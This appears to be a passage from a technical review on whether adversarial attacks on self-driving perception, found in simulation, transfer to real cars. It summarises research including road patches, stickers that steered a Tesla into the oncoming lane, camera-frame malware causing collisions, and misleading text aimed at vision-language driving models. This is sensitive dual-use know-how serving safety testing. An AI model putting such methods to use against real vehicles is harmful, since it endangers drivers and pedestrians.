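Re-rendering raised the rates slightly, while the manoeuvres raised them to about 7 to 19 times the re-rendered level, so the renderer accounts for little of the increase. In a smaller test of UniAD on 20 scenes, paths from the generative model alone caused failures in 0.80% of samples, compared with 6.17% for the full search, so the optimisation did raise the failure rate.

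Xu and colleagues also found that different models often failed in the same scenes. When they kept only the scenes in which one model failed, each of the other models failed in 45% to 85% of them. This overlap is weak evidence of strong transfer between models, because a scene counts as a failure if any one of its roughly 39 samples fails. At UniAD's average failure rate of 3.95% per sample, independent failures would produce at least one in 79% of scenes. Failures within a scene probably cluster, which would lower that figure. Comparing the overlap with each model's failure rate across all the scenes would show how much carried over.

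*Challenger* is also an open-loop test, so the models can't brake late and recover, and the attacking car can't respond to them. Xu and colleagues ran no physical tests and say the method does not replace closed-loop or real-world tests.

### When a search finds a fault in the simulator

A search can find an attack that exploits a fault in the simulator instead of a weakness in the policy. For example, the simplest way for ACERO to rewind is to move both cars back to where they were one step earlier. But the driving software may still hold camera frames recorded after that point, which can disrupt a network that uses several frames at once. A search that tries many commands could then select one that works only because of these leftover frames. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by restarting the scene and replaying every command up to the chosen point, which takes longer.

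Features missing from a simulator can mislead a search in the same way. None of the simulators that Song and colleagues considered supports automatic emergency braking, and the researchers acknowledge that a real car that has it might avoid some of the collisions. A fault in the driving software's settings, by contrast, could also affect a real car that uses those settings. One Autoware crash occurred because a parameter for slowing down defaulted to zero, and the crash disappeared when the researchers set the parameter to 3.

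Even a simulator without such obvious faults will mislead a search to some extent, because the search selects the highest scores. Suppose the sideways deviation in simulation is the real deviation plus an independent simulator error, and that both vary normally around zero, with standard deviations σ_r and σ_e. For a pattern with simulated deviation d, the expected real deviation is

d · σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²)

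If the patterns' real effects and the simulator's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the best of 1,000 random patterns will make the car deviate by about 1.4 metres in simulation but only about 0.7 metres in reality. A car with 0.9 metres to spare would stay in its lane. If the standard deviation of the simulator's errors is only 0.1 metres, the best pattern causes a deviation of about 1.02 metres in simulation and 0.92 metres in reality, just enough to leave the lane. Rare but very large errors are worse, because an efficient search would probably find a fault that affects one pattern in a thousand, while random tests would seldom reveal it.

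None of these searches ended in a trial on a real car, so they give no direct evidence of how much the usual precautions help. One precaution is to vary the lighting, colours, camera noise and tyre grip during the search, as Athalye and colleagues varied the appearance of their printed objects. A fault that appears under only one setting then adds little to the average score. Yang and colleagues varied the weather only after the search, which tests a pattern's robustness but doesn't improve it.

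Coarse patterns also help, because a few plain rectangles can't exploit a flaw in how the simulator draws fine texture. They may make the attack weaker, as the lower penalties for single rectangles suggest. Constraints such as ACERO's, or a penalty on implausible scenes, keep the search from relying on situations that the simulator was never built to handle, but they don't detect faults in ordinary scenes.

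A team can also score each pattern in two simulators, which often disagree, and average the scores. In the example with equal standard deviations of 0.3 metres, this would raise the share of the deviation expected to be real from one half to two thirds if the simulators' errors were independent. Simulators that share a game engine or a vehicle model may also share its errors, which would make the gain smaller.

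## Trials on real cars

A few teams have tried attacks on physical vehicles, from a toy car to a Tesla. In most of these trials, part of the attack was still digital, usually the adversarial pattern. The conclusions a trial can support about transfer from simulation to real vehicles depend on which of its parts were real: the scene, the pattern, the camera, the vehicle and the driving policy.

### A small car and its digital twin

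Stocco and colleagues tried the same kinds of attack on their 1:16-scale car and on its digital twin. The car drove at up to 5 km/h round an indoor track 11 metres long. For each of three driving networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), they computed two images of small pixel changes, one to push the steering left and one to push it right, whatever is in the camera frame. Software added one of these images to the camera frames, at normal or double strength, either for the whole lap or only near one of the four bends. This gave 12 laps per network in each environment.

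| Network | Failed in simulation | Failed on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| All three | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

A lap counts as a failure if the car left the track, even if it later returned. DAVE-2 and Epoch failed every lap in simulation, so each of the 22 failures on the real car matches a failure in simulation. The reproduction rate is therefore 22 out of 32, or 69%.

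That average combines very different results for the three networks. All of DAVE-2's failures recurred, as did 10 of Epoch's 12, but none of Chauffeur's 8 did. The 36 laps in each environment used only six perturbation images, two for each network, so they provide much less evidence than 36 separate attacks would.

The simulated and real cars ran separately trained networks, each with its own digital perturbations. The 69% therefore measures how well one method of attack carried over, not the share of patterns found in simulation that would work on a real car.

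Stocco and colleagues suggest that the attacks were weaker on the real car because real images are more varied and noisier. Camera noise can't have damaged the perturbation itself, because software added the perturbation after the camera had recorded the frame. If their explanation is right, the networks trained on real images had probably learned to ignore small pixel changes. But two networks with different weights can differ in many ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this difference.

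Ordinary image disturbances caused more failures on the real car than in simulation. The team drove 285 laps in each environment with blur, noise, fog and similar effects added to the frames. The car left the track permanently in 152 of the simulated laps and 191 of the real ones. Blur and changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation caused nearly all of the increase. Tests in the twin therefore underestimated the danger of ordinary disturbances and overestimated that of attacks, so no single correction factor would turn their results into predictions for the real car.

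These laps also provide a rough control. On the real car, Chauffeur failed 12 of 20 laps with ordinary noise and none of the 12 attacked with an optimised perturbation. DAVE-2 failed 13 of 20 laps with noise and all 12 under attack. The noise came in five strengths that weren't matched to the attack, so the results don't measure how much the attack adds to the failure rate beyond the effect of noise. They do suggest that some of DAVE-2's failures under attack happened because many kinds of disturbance can make the network fail.

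Stocco and colleagues conclude that teams can reliably test attacks in simulation alone, because no attack had a worse result on the real car than in simulation. The evidence for this is weak. Only four of the 36 attacked laps succeeded in simulation, and although the matching laps on the real car also succeeded, four are too few to show that simulation rarely gives false confidence. In 28 of the other 32, the simulated car left the track for good, so the real car could hardly have done worse.

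### A pattern optimised in a rendered copy of a room

In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (2023), Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues transferred the adversarial pattern itself from simulation to a real car and used the same driving policy in both. The car was small and radio-controlled, and it followed a square of green tape around a room.

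They first took 2,161 images of the room with a phone, some while walking around and others with the phone mounted on the car. They used these images to fit a neural radiance field, which stores a colour and a density for each point in space. They then placed a virtual cube at one corner of the track, where the car would see it as it turned, and searched for the cube colours that would push the car furthest off its line.

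At each time step t, the simulation computes

image_t = h(x_t, θ)

steering_t = π(image_t)

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, steering_t)

Here x_t is the car's position and heading, θ the colours of the cube, h the renderer, π the driving policy and f a simple model of how the car moves when steered. The goal is to find the θ that gives the largest total cross-track error over the run.

Every step in this loop has a gradient, which CARLA can't provide. The method simulates the run once, then works backwards from the last step to find how changing the steering at each moment would have affected the rest of the route. It combines this with how each colour affects the image and how the image affects the steering. The result shows how to change each colour to increase the error over the whole run, not just in one frame.

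When a car is pushed off its line, its view of the room changes. The researchers included this effect of feedback in the simulated run but left it out of the gradient because it made the search erratic. They also found that some attacks were very sensitive to the car's position, so they optimised each pattern for several starting positions at once.

The policy was trained on 9,584 real images and 12,000 rendered ones, so it could drive in simulation and on the real car with the same weights. A change of model therefore could not explain a failed attack on the real car.

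The team tested the patterns on the real car in two ways. In the first, a tracking system located the car and a green screen, and software drew one face of the cube over the screen in the camera feed. In the second, a 27-inch monitor in the room displayed the pattern. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the total cross-track error (no unit stated) over five patterns. The last column is the error with optimised patterns minus the error with random ones.

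| Setting | Random patterns | Optimised patterns | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered room | 34 ± 4 | 157 ± 1 | 123 |
| Real room, pattern added to the camera feed | 46 ± 3 | 248 ± 72 | 202 |
| Real room, pattern on a monitor | 47 ± 3 | 76 ± 48 | 29 |

The retained effect is about 164% (202/123) when software adds the pattern and about 24% (29/123) when the monitor displays it. The paper's own baseline is the error without any pattern, 48, but this was measured only in the real room. Using it for both settings gives retained effects of about 183% and 26%, so the choice of baseline makes little difference to the monitor result.

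The errors add up over the run, so a car that leaves the track and doesn't return keeps adding to its total. An effect above 100% therefore doesn't necessarily mean the real car was easier to fool. The spread of 72 suggests that the five patterns had very different effects.

The monitor result is weak evidence. With five patterns and a standard deviation of 48, the standard error is about 21, so a difference of 29 could easily be due to chance. The mean and standard deviation would be the same if four patterns had given an error of about 54, close to the random patterns' error, and the fifth about 162. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues report that the car left the track "on occasion" with the optimised patterns and never with the random ones. This is some evidence that a displayed pattern can work, but it doesn't show that such patterns usually work.

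The two real-room tests used the same car, policy and room, so the drop from 202 to 29 most likely comes from viewing the pattern through a lens. The researchers suspect that the monitor changed the pattern's appearance. Some of the attacks were so sensitive that a small error in the monitor's position could also have contributed.

The researchers ran a similar test with the CARLA simulator in place of the real world, using two small cars and three fire hydrants as the coloured objects. They optimised the colours in a neural copy of a CARLA junction, then put the objects into CARLA itself. Measured against random colours, the attacks kept about 42% of their effect on a straight route, 31% on a right turn and 41% on a left turn. The test involved no printing, daylight or real vehicle, so slight differences between a neural copy and the scene it copies can be enough to remove more than half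 of an attack's effect.

After the team retrained the CARLA policy on images of the attacks, the car's error returned to about its normal level. The team calls this result preliminary. It suggests that a software update can stop even an attack that had transferred well.

### Dirty patches on a full-size road

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) targets openpilot's lane centring, which finds the lane lines with a camera and steers the car between them. The attack uses a road patch covered in grey stains that look like dirt. The patch leaves the real lane lines visible, and its stains are always darker than the lines.

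The steering system limits how much the patch can steer the car in one frame. On the vehicles studied, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, or 1.25° before the next camera frame. At 72 km/h, this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres in that time.

The patch has to keep working as the car drifts, so Sato and colleagues start from recorded frames and compute how the misled car would move. They warp each later frame to show the road and the patch from the car's new position. They then search for a pattern of stains on the patch that would bend the predicted lane to one side across the whole sequence.

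They tested the attack in four ways, each with different physical parts.

Researchers took 40 ten-second clips of drives on real roads and attacked each one twice, once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. An attack counted as a success if the computed path left the lane within 2.5 seconds, a typical driver's reaction time. At least 97.5% of the 80 attacks succeeded. Software added the patches to the recorded frames, and a formula calculated how the car would move.

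This test also showed that modelling the car's movement matters. With patches 12 metres long, the full method succeeded in 66% of cases. A version optimised for random views of a single frame never succeeded, and plain white lines drawn on the road succeeded in 2.5% of cases.

**A miniature road.** The team printed a road and a patch on paper at 1:12 scale and pointed openpilot's camera at them from a tripod. Without the patch, the model gave a steering angle of 0.9° to the right. With the patch, it gave 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° it had predicted for that frame. The angle stayed between 20° and 24° to the left in 12 lighting conditions, from dusk to an overcast midday, and at 23.4° or more from 45 viewpoints. The test didn't cover direct sun, which is many times brighter than any of these conditions. The print, camera and model were real, but there was no moving vehicle.

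In a driving simulator, a patch 70 metres long made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from all 18 starting positions. The test was closed-loop but had no physical parts.

The researchers drove a Toyota Camry running openpilot down a dead-end road at 45 km/h. They replaced the lane model's output with a recording of its output under attack in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 attacked runs and in none of the 10 normal ones. The car's collision warning sounded in five of the attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never came on.

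The Camry runs are good evidence that the controller and the car's other safety features don't prevent a crash once the lane model gives the wrong output for long enough. They can't show that a patch would keep the output wrong for that long. Since the recording was fixed in advance, the lane model presumably couldn't correct the car's drift, as it might on a real patch.

The miniature test measured how a printed patch affects the model's output, and the Camry test measured how that output affects the car's movement. Together they make a working road patch plausible, but each test assumed that the other half of the attack worked. A patch that works on a camera on a tripod might lose some of its effect when the camera is vibrating at 45 km/h, and the Camry test could not show this loss because it applied the attack at full strength. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A full trial would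 have been dangerous because they had no private test site and openpilot would not engage on the Camry below 45 km/h.

### Stickers in front of a Tesla

In an earlier trial, both the pattern and the car were real. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how a few small marks on the road led a Tesla Model S 75 with 2018 software into the lane for oncoming traffic. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the researchers first found that Autopilot coped well with damaged or unclear lane lines, then found that it would also detect a lane where there was none.

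*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* started with a picture from the car's camera, not with a driving simulator. Adding three tiny squares to the picture made the vision module report a lane with high confidence. The researchers then put stickers on a real road, and the car followed the false lane. According to the passage quoted by Boing Boing (2019), this happened because the system relied only on its camera to recognize lanes. A car able to detect that the false lane led into oncoming traffic could have ignored it.

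The Drive quotes Tesla, which began its response by pointing out that the researchers had altered the physical environment around the car. That may affect how worried drivers should be, but it doesn't count against the finding, because it is true of any physical attack.

This is stronger evidence about a real car than the other trials provide, because nothing between the sticker and the wheels was simulated. But it was a demonstration, so it shows that an attack can work but not how often. The attack also depended on the location, since Sato and colleagues note that the stickers were on a part of the road without lane lines. Their own white lines, drawn on roads with lane lines, rarely affected openpilot even when they were 12 metres long, whereas the Tesla stickers covered less than 5 metres.

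Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, followed this up by searching systematically for markings and running extensive experiments on a Tesla Model S. They report that very unobtrusive marks can create a false lane and mislead the car while it steers itself. At a crossroads, one such lane led the car towards oncoming traffic.

Both Tesla studies therefore provide evidence for print transfer and behaviour transfer on a production car. They provide less evidence about attacks found in simulation, because their searches started from the target car's own pictures and vision module and so avoided many of the errors that a simulated road, camera or policy would introduce.

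### A false distance to the car ahead

Attacks can also target speed control. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, and openpilot estimates that distance partly from camera images. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the vehicle in front seem further away so that the car would speed up when it should brake.

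The attack runs as malicious software inside the car. When the car is close behind another vehicle and gaining on it, the software adds a faint patch to the part of each camera frame that shows that vehicle. It keeps improving the patch with each new frame, moving and resizing it to follow the vehicle. In CARLA simulations without emergency braking or a driver to intervene, the attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. Random patches added at the same moments caused collisions in 0.7% of runs.

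The researchers then installed openpilot on a Lexus NX. With the car parked between 10 and 50 metres behind another vehicle, the patch changed the estimated distance by 16.2 metres on average. On the road, they ran two copies of the model at once, giving normal images to one and altered images to the other. The altered images increased the estimate by 15.3 metres on average. This test was open-loop, meaning the altered images were not used to drive the car.

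For the closed-loop test, the researchers built a mock car from plastic pipe, stuck a photograph of a car's rear end to it and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus approached from 50 metres away with its cruise speed set to 28 mph (45 km/h). Without the attack, the Lexus detected the mock car and followed it safely at about 5 mph. When the researchers ran the attack, the Lexus hit the mock car, although its emergency braking system was active. The system gave a warning about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers allow for a driver to react.

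The attack caused a real collision by altering a real car's camera images, but it computed a new patch on the car. The experiment therefore shows that the method works in both simulation and reality, but not that a particular patch transfers from one to the other. The mock car may also have made the attack easier. Plastic pipe probably reflects radar less strongly than a steel body, so the radar may have corrected the camera's estimate less than it would with a real vehicle ahead.

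Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead show the patch on a monitor at the back of another car. The patches they tested changed pixel values by at most 1.5% of their range, or about four steps out of 255. Changes that small may be lost when a monitor shows them in daylight and a second camera films them, so the results are weak evidence about whether a physical version would work. In simulation, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell to 48.7% when the emergency braking had its own camera, which the attack could not reach.

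### Vision-language driving models

Recent attacks also target vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. In driving, developers use them to describe the scene, explain a decision or choose an action. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces a texture that covers a whole vehicle. It argues that earlier methods "lack physical realizability" and work poorly when light, distance and angle change. This coverage should keep the pattern visible from more directions than a single patch would.

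*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks delivered by interfering with the camera or its images, or by placing an optimised patch in the scene. It counts an attack as successful if the model's answers score worse or if the driving agent behaves in a way likely to cause an accident. Only the second outcome counts towards behaviour transfer.

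Misleading text is another possible attack on these models, and *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on it. Text should survive printing better than a faint pixel pattern, because sign makers already choose letters that people can read from a distance. It must still be large enough for the model to read in time, and the model must treat it as relevant to driving. A trial with a moving vehicle would need a control sign of the same size and style with harmless words, to show that the car responded to the message and not just to an unexpected sign.

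### Where the attacks lost their effect

The trials on small cars suggest that an attack can lose much of its effect when a camera views the pattern. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues' optimised patterns worked well when software added them to the camera feed, but kept only about a quarter of their effect when shown on a monitor. Sato and colleagues' printed patch changed the steering output about as much as predicted. Its design used only shades of grey and allowed for errors in the printer, lighting and camera, which may explain the difference. But the first result comes from five patterns on a moving car and the second from a patch in front of a stationary camera, so the comparison is only suggestive.

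No trial in the table below put a physical copy of a pattern found in closed-loop simulation on the road and compared it with a random pattern, using a full-size moving car that ran the same policy as in the simulation. The monitor test comes closest, but it used a small car in a room.

| Trial | Physical parts | Artificial parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues, 1:16-scale car | Track, camera, car | Perturbation added to frames; separate policies and perturbations for simulation and reality | 22 of 32 simulated failures recurred |
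| Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues, camera feed | Room, camera, small car | Pattern added to frames | About 164% of the effect retained |
| Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues, monitor | Room, displayed pattern, camera, small car | None during the drive | About 24% of the effect retained, possibly by chance |
| Sato and colleagues, miniature | Printed road and patch, openpilot camera | 1:12 scale; no moving vehicle | Steering output of 24.5°, compared with 23.4° predicted |
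| Sato and colleagues, Camry | Road, car, controller | Lane model's output replaced with a recording | 10 of 10 attacked runs ended in a collision, 0 of 10 normal runs |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla | Road, stickers, camera, car | None during the drive; marks first tried in a camera picture | Car entered the oncoming lane |
| Jing and colleagues, Tesla | Road, markings, camera, car | None during the drive | Car followed false lanes |
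| Zhou and colleagues, Lexus | Road, camera, car | Patch added to frames; mock car ahead | Car hit the mock car |

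## Rebuilding a test site and replaying failures on it

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues rebuilt a real test track in a simulator, searched the simulation for dangerous traffic scenarios, and then replayed some of them on the track with a full-size car. They did not search for adversarial patterns, but a team could use much the same procedure for them.

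### Traffic scenarios replayed at GoMentum Station

Fremont and colleagues used GoMentum Station, a proving ground in California, and LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. In their scenario, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of the car and hesitates partway. They described it in Scenic, a programming language in which a tester can give a range of values instead of a fixed one. The ranges covered when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. A companion tool, VerifAI, picked values from these ranges, ran the simulation and checked each run against a safety requirement.

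About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team selected seven cases, some safe and some unsafe in simulation, and ran them 23 times on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe in simulation | 1 run | 14 runs |

When the team replayed simulated cases on the test site, 62.5% of the runs based on unsafe cases were unsafe, compared with 6.7% of those based on safe cases. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing what to test. Most trials of attacks don't replay safe cases, so they can't make this comparison.

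These are percentages of runs, and 23 runs of seven cases provide less evidence than 23 separate cases would. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 62.5% figure would be about 24% to 91%.

The one test that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track matters more than it seems to, because nearly all the simulated tests were safe. If the track rates applied to all 1,294 tests, the 26 or so unsafe ones would produce about 16 real failures and the 1,268 safe ones about 85, so most of the real failures would be in tests that the simulated car had passed. One run is far too little evidence for that estimate, and the selected cases probably weren't typical of the rest. But it shows why a team should replay more than a few of the tests that the simulated car passed.

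A difference in timing alone could reverse the result of a scenario like this one. A car at 20 km/h covers 2.8 metres in half a second, so a dummy that sets off half a second late can turn a near miss into a comfortable gap. A stationary printed pattern avoids this problem but depends much more on colour and light, so the 62.5% figure doesn't predict results for adversarial patterns.

### Surveying the site and measuring the car

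Building a digital twin of a whole route takes a great deal of work. *DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a CARLA copy of an 18-kilometre route with more than 1,200 hand-made buildings, 10,000 traffic signs and 20,000 other objects. Some sites already have a twin. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the Mcity proving ground's twin as a complete digital replica of the facility.

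A trial at one bend needs only what the car's sensors detect on the approach, but in more detail. The surveyors should record the lane lines, kerbs, road slope, existing signs and anything that casts a shadow. They should also photograph the road surface wet and dry, because its brightness affects how much a pattern stands out.

The camera's mounting angle needs particular care if the pattern lies on the road. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, a marking 10 metres ahead appears 8° below the horizon. If the simulated camera points half a degree too high or too low, the marking appears where one 9.4 or 10.7 metres away, respectively, should be. For a marking 20 metres ahead, the same error shifts the apparent position by two to three metres. The team can find the angle by photographing markers at surveyed positions and adjusting the simulated camera until the simulated markers appear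 at the same pixels as in the photograph.

The simulation must also reproduce how the car responds to commands. In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave identical commands to a small car and its simulated copy. Over three seconds of straight driving, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car travelled 0.87 metres further. On left turns, the real car's turning radius averaged 1.79 metres and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller. On right turns, the radii differed by only 0.16 metres. They suggest that the real car steers asymmetrically and that the simulated car was probably calibrated using right turns.

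A search in that twin would overrate attacks that push the car to the left, because the simulated car turns left too sharply. A team should therefore measure steering in both directions at several speeds, along with braking and the delay before each command takes effect. These measurements don't require the driving policy, so the team can make them before any attack exists.

### Comparing ordinary drives

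Before searching for attacks, the team should check that the car drives the same way in simulation and at the real site when there is no attack. Rößle and colleagues' digital twin can replay a recorded drive in two ways, each suited to a different part of this check.

In kinematic replay, the simulator bypasses its own physics and puts the test car and all other road users at their recorded positions ten times a second. This produces a simulated image to match each real one. The team can run the policy on both sets of images and compare its outputs frame by frame, with the same movement in both. The test is open-loop, meaning the policy's outputs don't control the car, so it checks only the images and the policy's reaction to them.

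In interactive re-simulation, the policy drives the test car, while CARLA's autopilot steers the other vehicles along their recorded paths and reacts to surrounding traffic. This closed-loop test includes the vehicle's physics. *DriveE2E*, the set of simulated intersections, currently uses a simpler method: other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the test car does. If an attack makes the car swerve into traffic, some collisions may occur only because the other road users don't brake.

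Real drives also differ from one another, and the team can use this variation to judge the twin. Suppose ten real drives through a bend differ from their average path by up to 12 centimetres. If the simulated path stays within 12 centimetres of the same average, these drives provide no evidence of a difference. If it runs 40 centimetres wide, the twin needs more work, because the distance an attack must push the car to force it out of its lane would differ by 40 centimetres between the simulation and the real road.

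Lambertenghi and colleagues compared paths by their Fréchet distance. If two people walk the two paths from start to finish, each free to slow down but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest rope that could join them throughout the walk. It depends on the order of the points, so two paths that cover the same ground in a different order don't count as equal.

A twin that passes this check on ordinary drives may still be inaccurate under attack, because a car that leaves its lane enters places and makes movements that those drives never covered. The team can partly fill this gap by having a driver steer off-centre on purpose and adding those runs to the comparison.

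Developers can also make the simulated images look more real. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) pairs real recordings from two South Korean districts with their simulated counterparts and trains an image generator to turn simulator output into realistic frames. This might narrow the gap between simulated and real images of ordinary scenery, but the generator could also redraw an adversarial pattern and remove the details that make it work. A team using such a generator should check whether it changes the pattern's colours.

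### Searching in more than one simulator

The choice of simulator can change which failures a search finds, even in a simple scene. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same pedestrian-warning system, PeVi, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene was a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. The researchers removed roadside buildings and the pedestrian's shadow to make the two versions as similar as possible.

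They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point in each simulator to find cases in which the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian. They kept 400 cases from each simulator and counted a case as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. Then they ran every case in the other simulator.

| Cases found in | Unsafe there | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
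|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 of 229 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 of 236 (90%) |

The two simulators in the first row agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. Of the other 171 cases, which were safe in PreScan, 38 became unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Across all 400 cases, the results matched in 211, or 53%. Randomly shuffling the Pro-SiVIC results would still have produced matches in about 47%.

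Differences in detection explain some of the mismatches. In 45 of the 151 cases that stopped being unsafe, PeVi detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC after missing them in PreScan. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. PeVi warns the driver but never brakes, so it can't have caused that change. The simulators must have moved the same car or pedestrian differently from the same starting values. In 62 of the 400 PreScan cases, the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian changed by at least 4 metres.

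The two searches also suggested different explanations for PeVi's failures. The only one they shared was that PeVi fails when the car travels at 72 km/h or more. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two sensor models, which Borg and colleagues could match only approximately. Their study didn't include a real car, so it can't show which simulator was closer to reality. They recommend using several simulators and choosing test measures that depend less on a simulator's inner workings.

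Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, combine simulators in a method they call "digital siblings". They tested lane-keeping networks on thousands of generated roads in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which use different physics engines. They grouped the roads by sharpest curvature and number of bends, then calculated the failure rate for each group in each simulator. The combined prediction is

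predicted failure rate = rate in BeamNG × rate in Udacity

The combined prediction is high only if the car often fails in both BeamNG and Udacity. It was compared with the failure rate in a third simulator, a digital twin of a 1:16-scale car. For the DAVE-2 network with plain simulated images, the correlation with the twin's failure rate was 0.65 for BeamNG, 0.58 for Udacity and 0.71 for the two combined. Across three networks and two kinds of image, the combination correlated more strongly than either simulator alone in four of the six comparisons, and less strongly than both in one.

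This is modest evidence for using two simulators, especially since the twin is also a simulator. In Stocco and colleagues' earlier experiments on the same type of car, the twin's steering outputs matched the car's well, but its cross-track errors did not. Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates also reduces false alarms at the risk of missing real failures, because the predicted rate is zero for any failure that occurs in only one simulator. A team with few track runs may accept that risk when choosing most of the patterns to print, but it should still test a few patterns on the track that worked in only one simulator, because one of the simulators was wrong about each of them.

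### A real car among virtual objects

An option between simulation and a full replay is to put a real car on an empty track and simulate part of its sensor input. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a tracking system reports the real car's position to the simulator, which computes the sensor data for that position and sends it to the driving system. The driving system's commands then move the real car. Mixed-reality tests also add virtual objects to the real camera images.

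Lambertenghi and colleagues used both methods with a small car that had to avoid two obstacles. They tested an end-to-end network that used the camera and a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor. Every run on an easy layout succeeded. The table shows the failures in a harder layout, which had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in a second room that the network had never seen.

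| Test | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network, hard layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end network, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one test, full simulation produced failures that did not occur in the real world, and in the other two it missed failures that did. Replacing the simulated car with a real one made little difference, but using real sensor data made the failure counts consistent with real-world results. The network had been trained only on real camera images, which may be why it failed on simulated ones.

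The researchers also found the cause of the modular system's failures by giving its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so the real-world failures came from perception. The Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

These results favour mixed reality, but they come from three tests with few runs. Failures can also differ even when the counts are equal. In the modular tests, the car hit the same obstacle in mixed reality as in the real runs, but it left the lane at slightly different times and places.

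The method is harder to use with full-size cars. Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, use scaled cars because full-size tests need a lot of space and money. Delay also causes larger position errors at road speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues' car received a command about every 50 milliseconds and averaged 0.61 m/s in straight-line tests, so it moved about 3 centimetres between commands. A car travelling at 54 km/h moves 75 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so a virtual sign drawn from a position that old would be 75 centimetres out of place along the road.

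Mcity has run such tests with full-size cars. In *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019), a simulator sent data about virtual vehicles to a real Audi A3. This setup can test how a car responds to other traffic, but the test couldn't include an attack on a camera because the Audi received only data about the virtual vehicles, not images of them.

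A more recent Mcity test also drew the virtual traffic into the camera images of a real car running Autoware. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports a variety of crashes over several laps, "consistent with the simulation testing results". This supports using the method for traffic scenarios. But calculating a reproduction rate would require matching each simulated failure with its own track run.

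*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform built specifically for adversarial tests. It connects the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles and includes 23 digital attacks on sensor data and 10 attacks designed for physical objects. For physical attacks, a differentiable renderer draws the pattern and CARLA draws the unchanged background. The platform supports two small laboratory vehicles and several commercial ones, including cars from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng. It can also record a driver's eye movements, brain activity and decisions to take over.

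The paper describes what the platform can do but reports no transfer results. The attacks and the surrounding traffic come from CARLA, so the adversarial object could be virtual even in a run with a real Tesla. A team could still use such a platform to discard weak attacks, because a pattern that fails when software draws it perfectly into a real car's camera feed is unlikely to work as a printed copy on the same stretch of road.

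### Choosing and building the physical tests

The search produces many patterns, but the team can build only a few. Those should include some that took the simulated car well out of its lane, some that caused a narrow failure or a near miss, and some that had little effect. The large failures are the most likely to recur on the real car even if the twin is somewhat inaccurate. The narrow ones show how accurately the twin predicts the point of failure, and the patterns with little effect can reveal real failures that the twin missed. Before going to the track, the team should write down the predicted path for each pattern and stop adjusting the twin, so that it can't tune the twin to match the results.

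The team then prints the patterns on matt material and measures them. To check the colours, the team can print a chart of the pattern's main colours, photograph it at the site with the car's own camera and compare the pixel values with those in the simulated image. This is better than relying on a colorimeter, which measures the colour of the ink, because the camera may record that colour differently. The team should also survey each sign's position and angle after installing it and record the light during every run.

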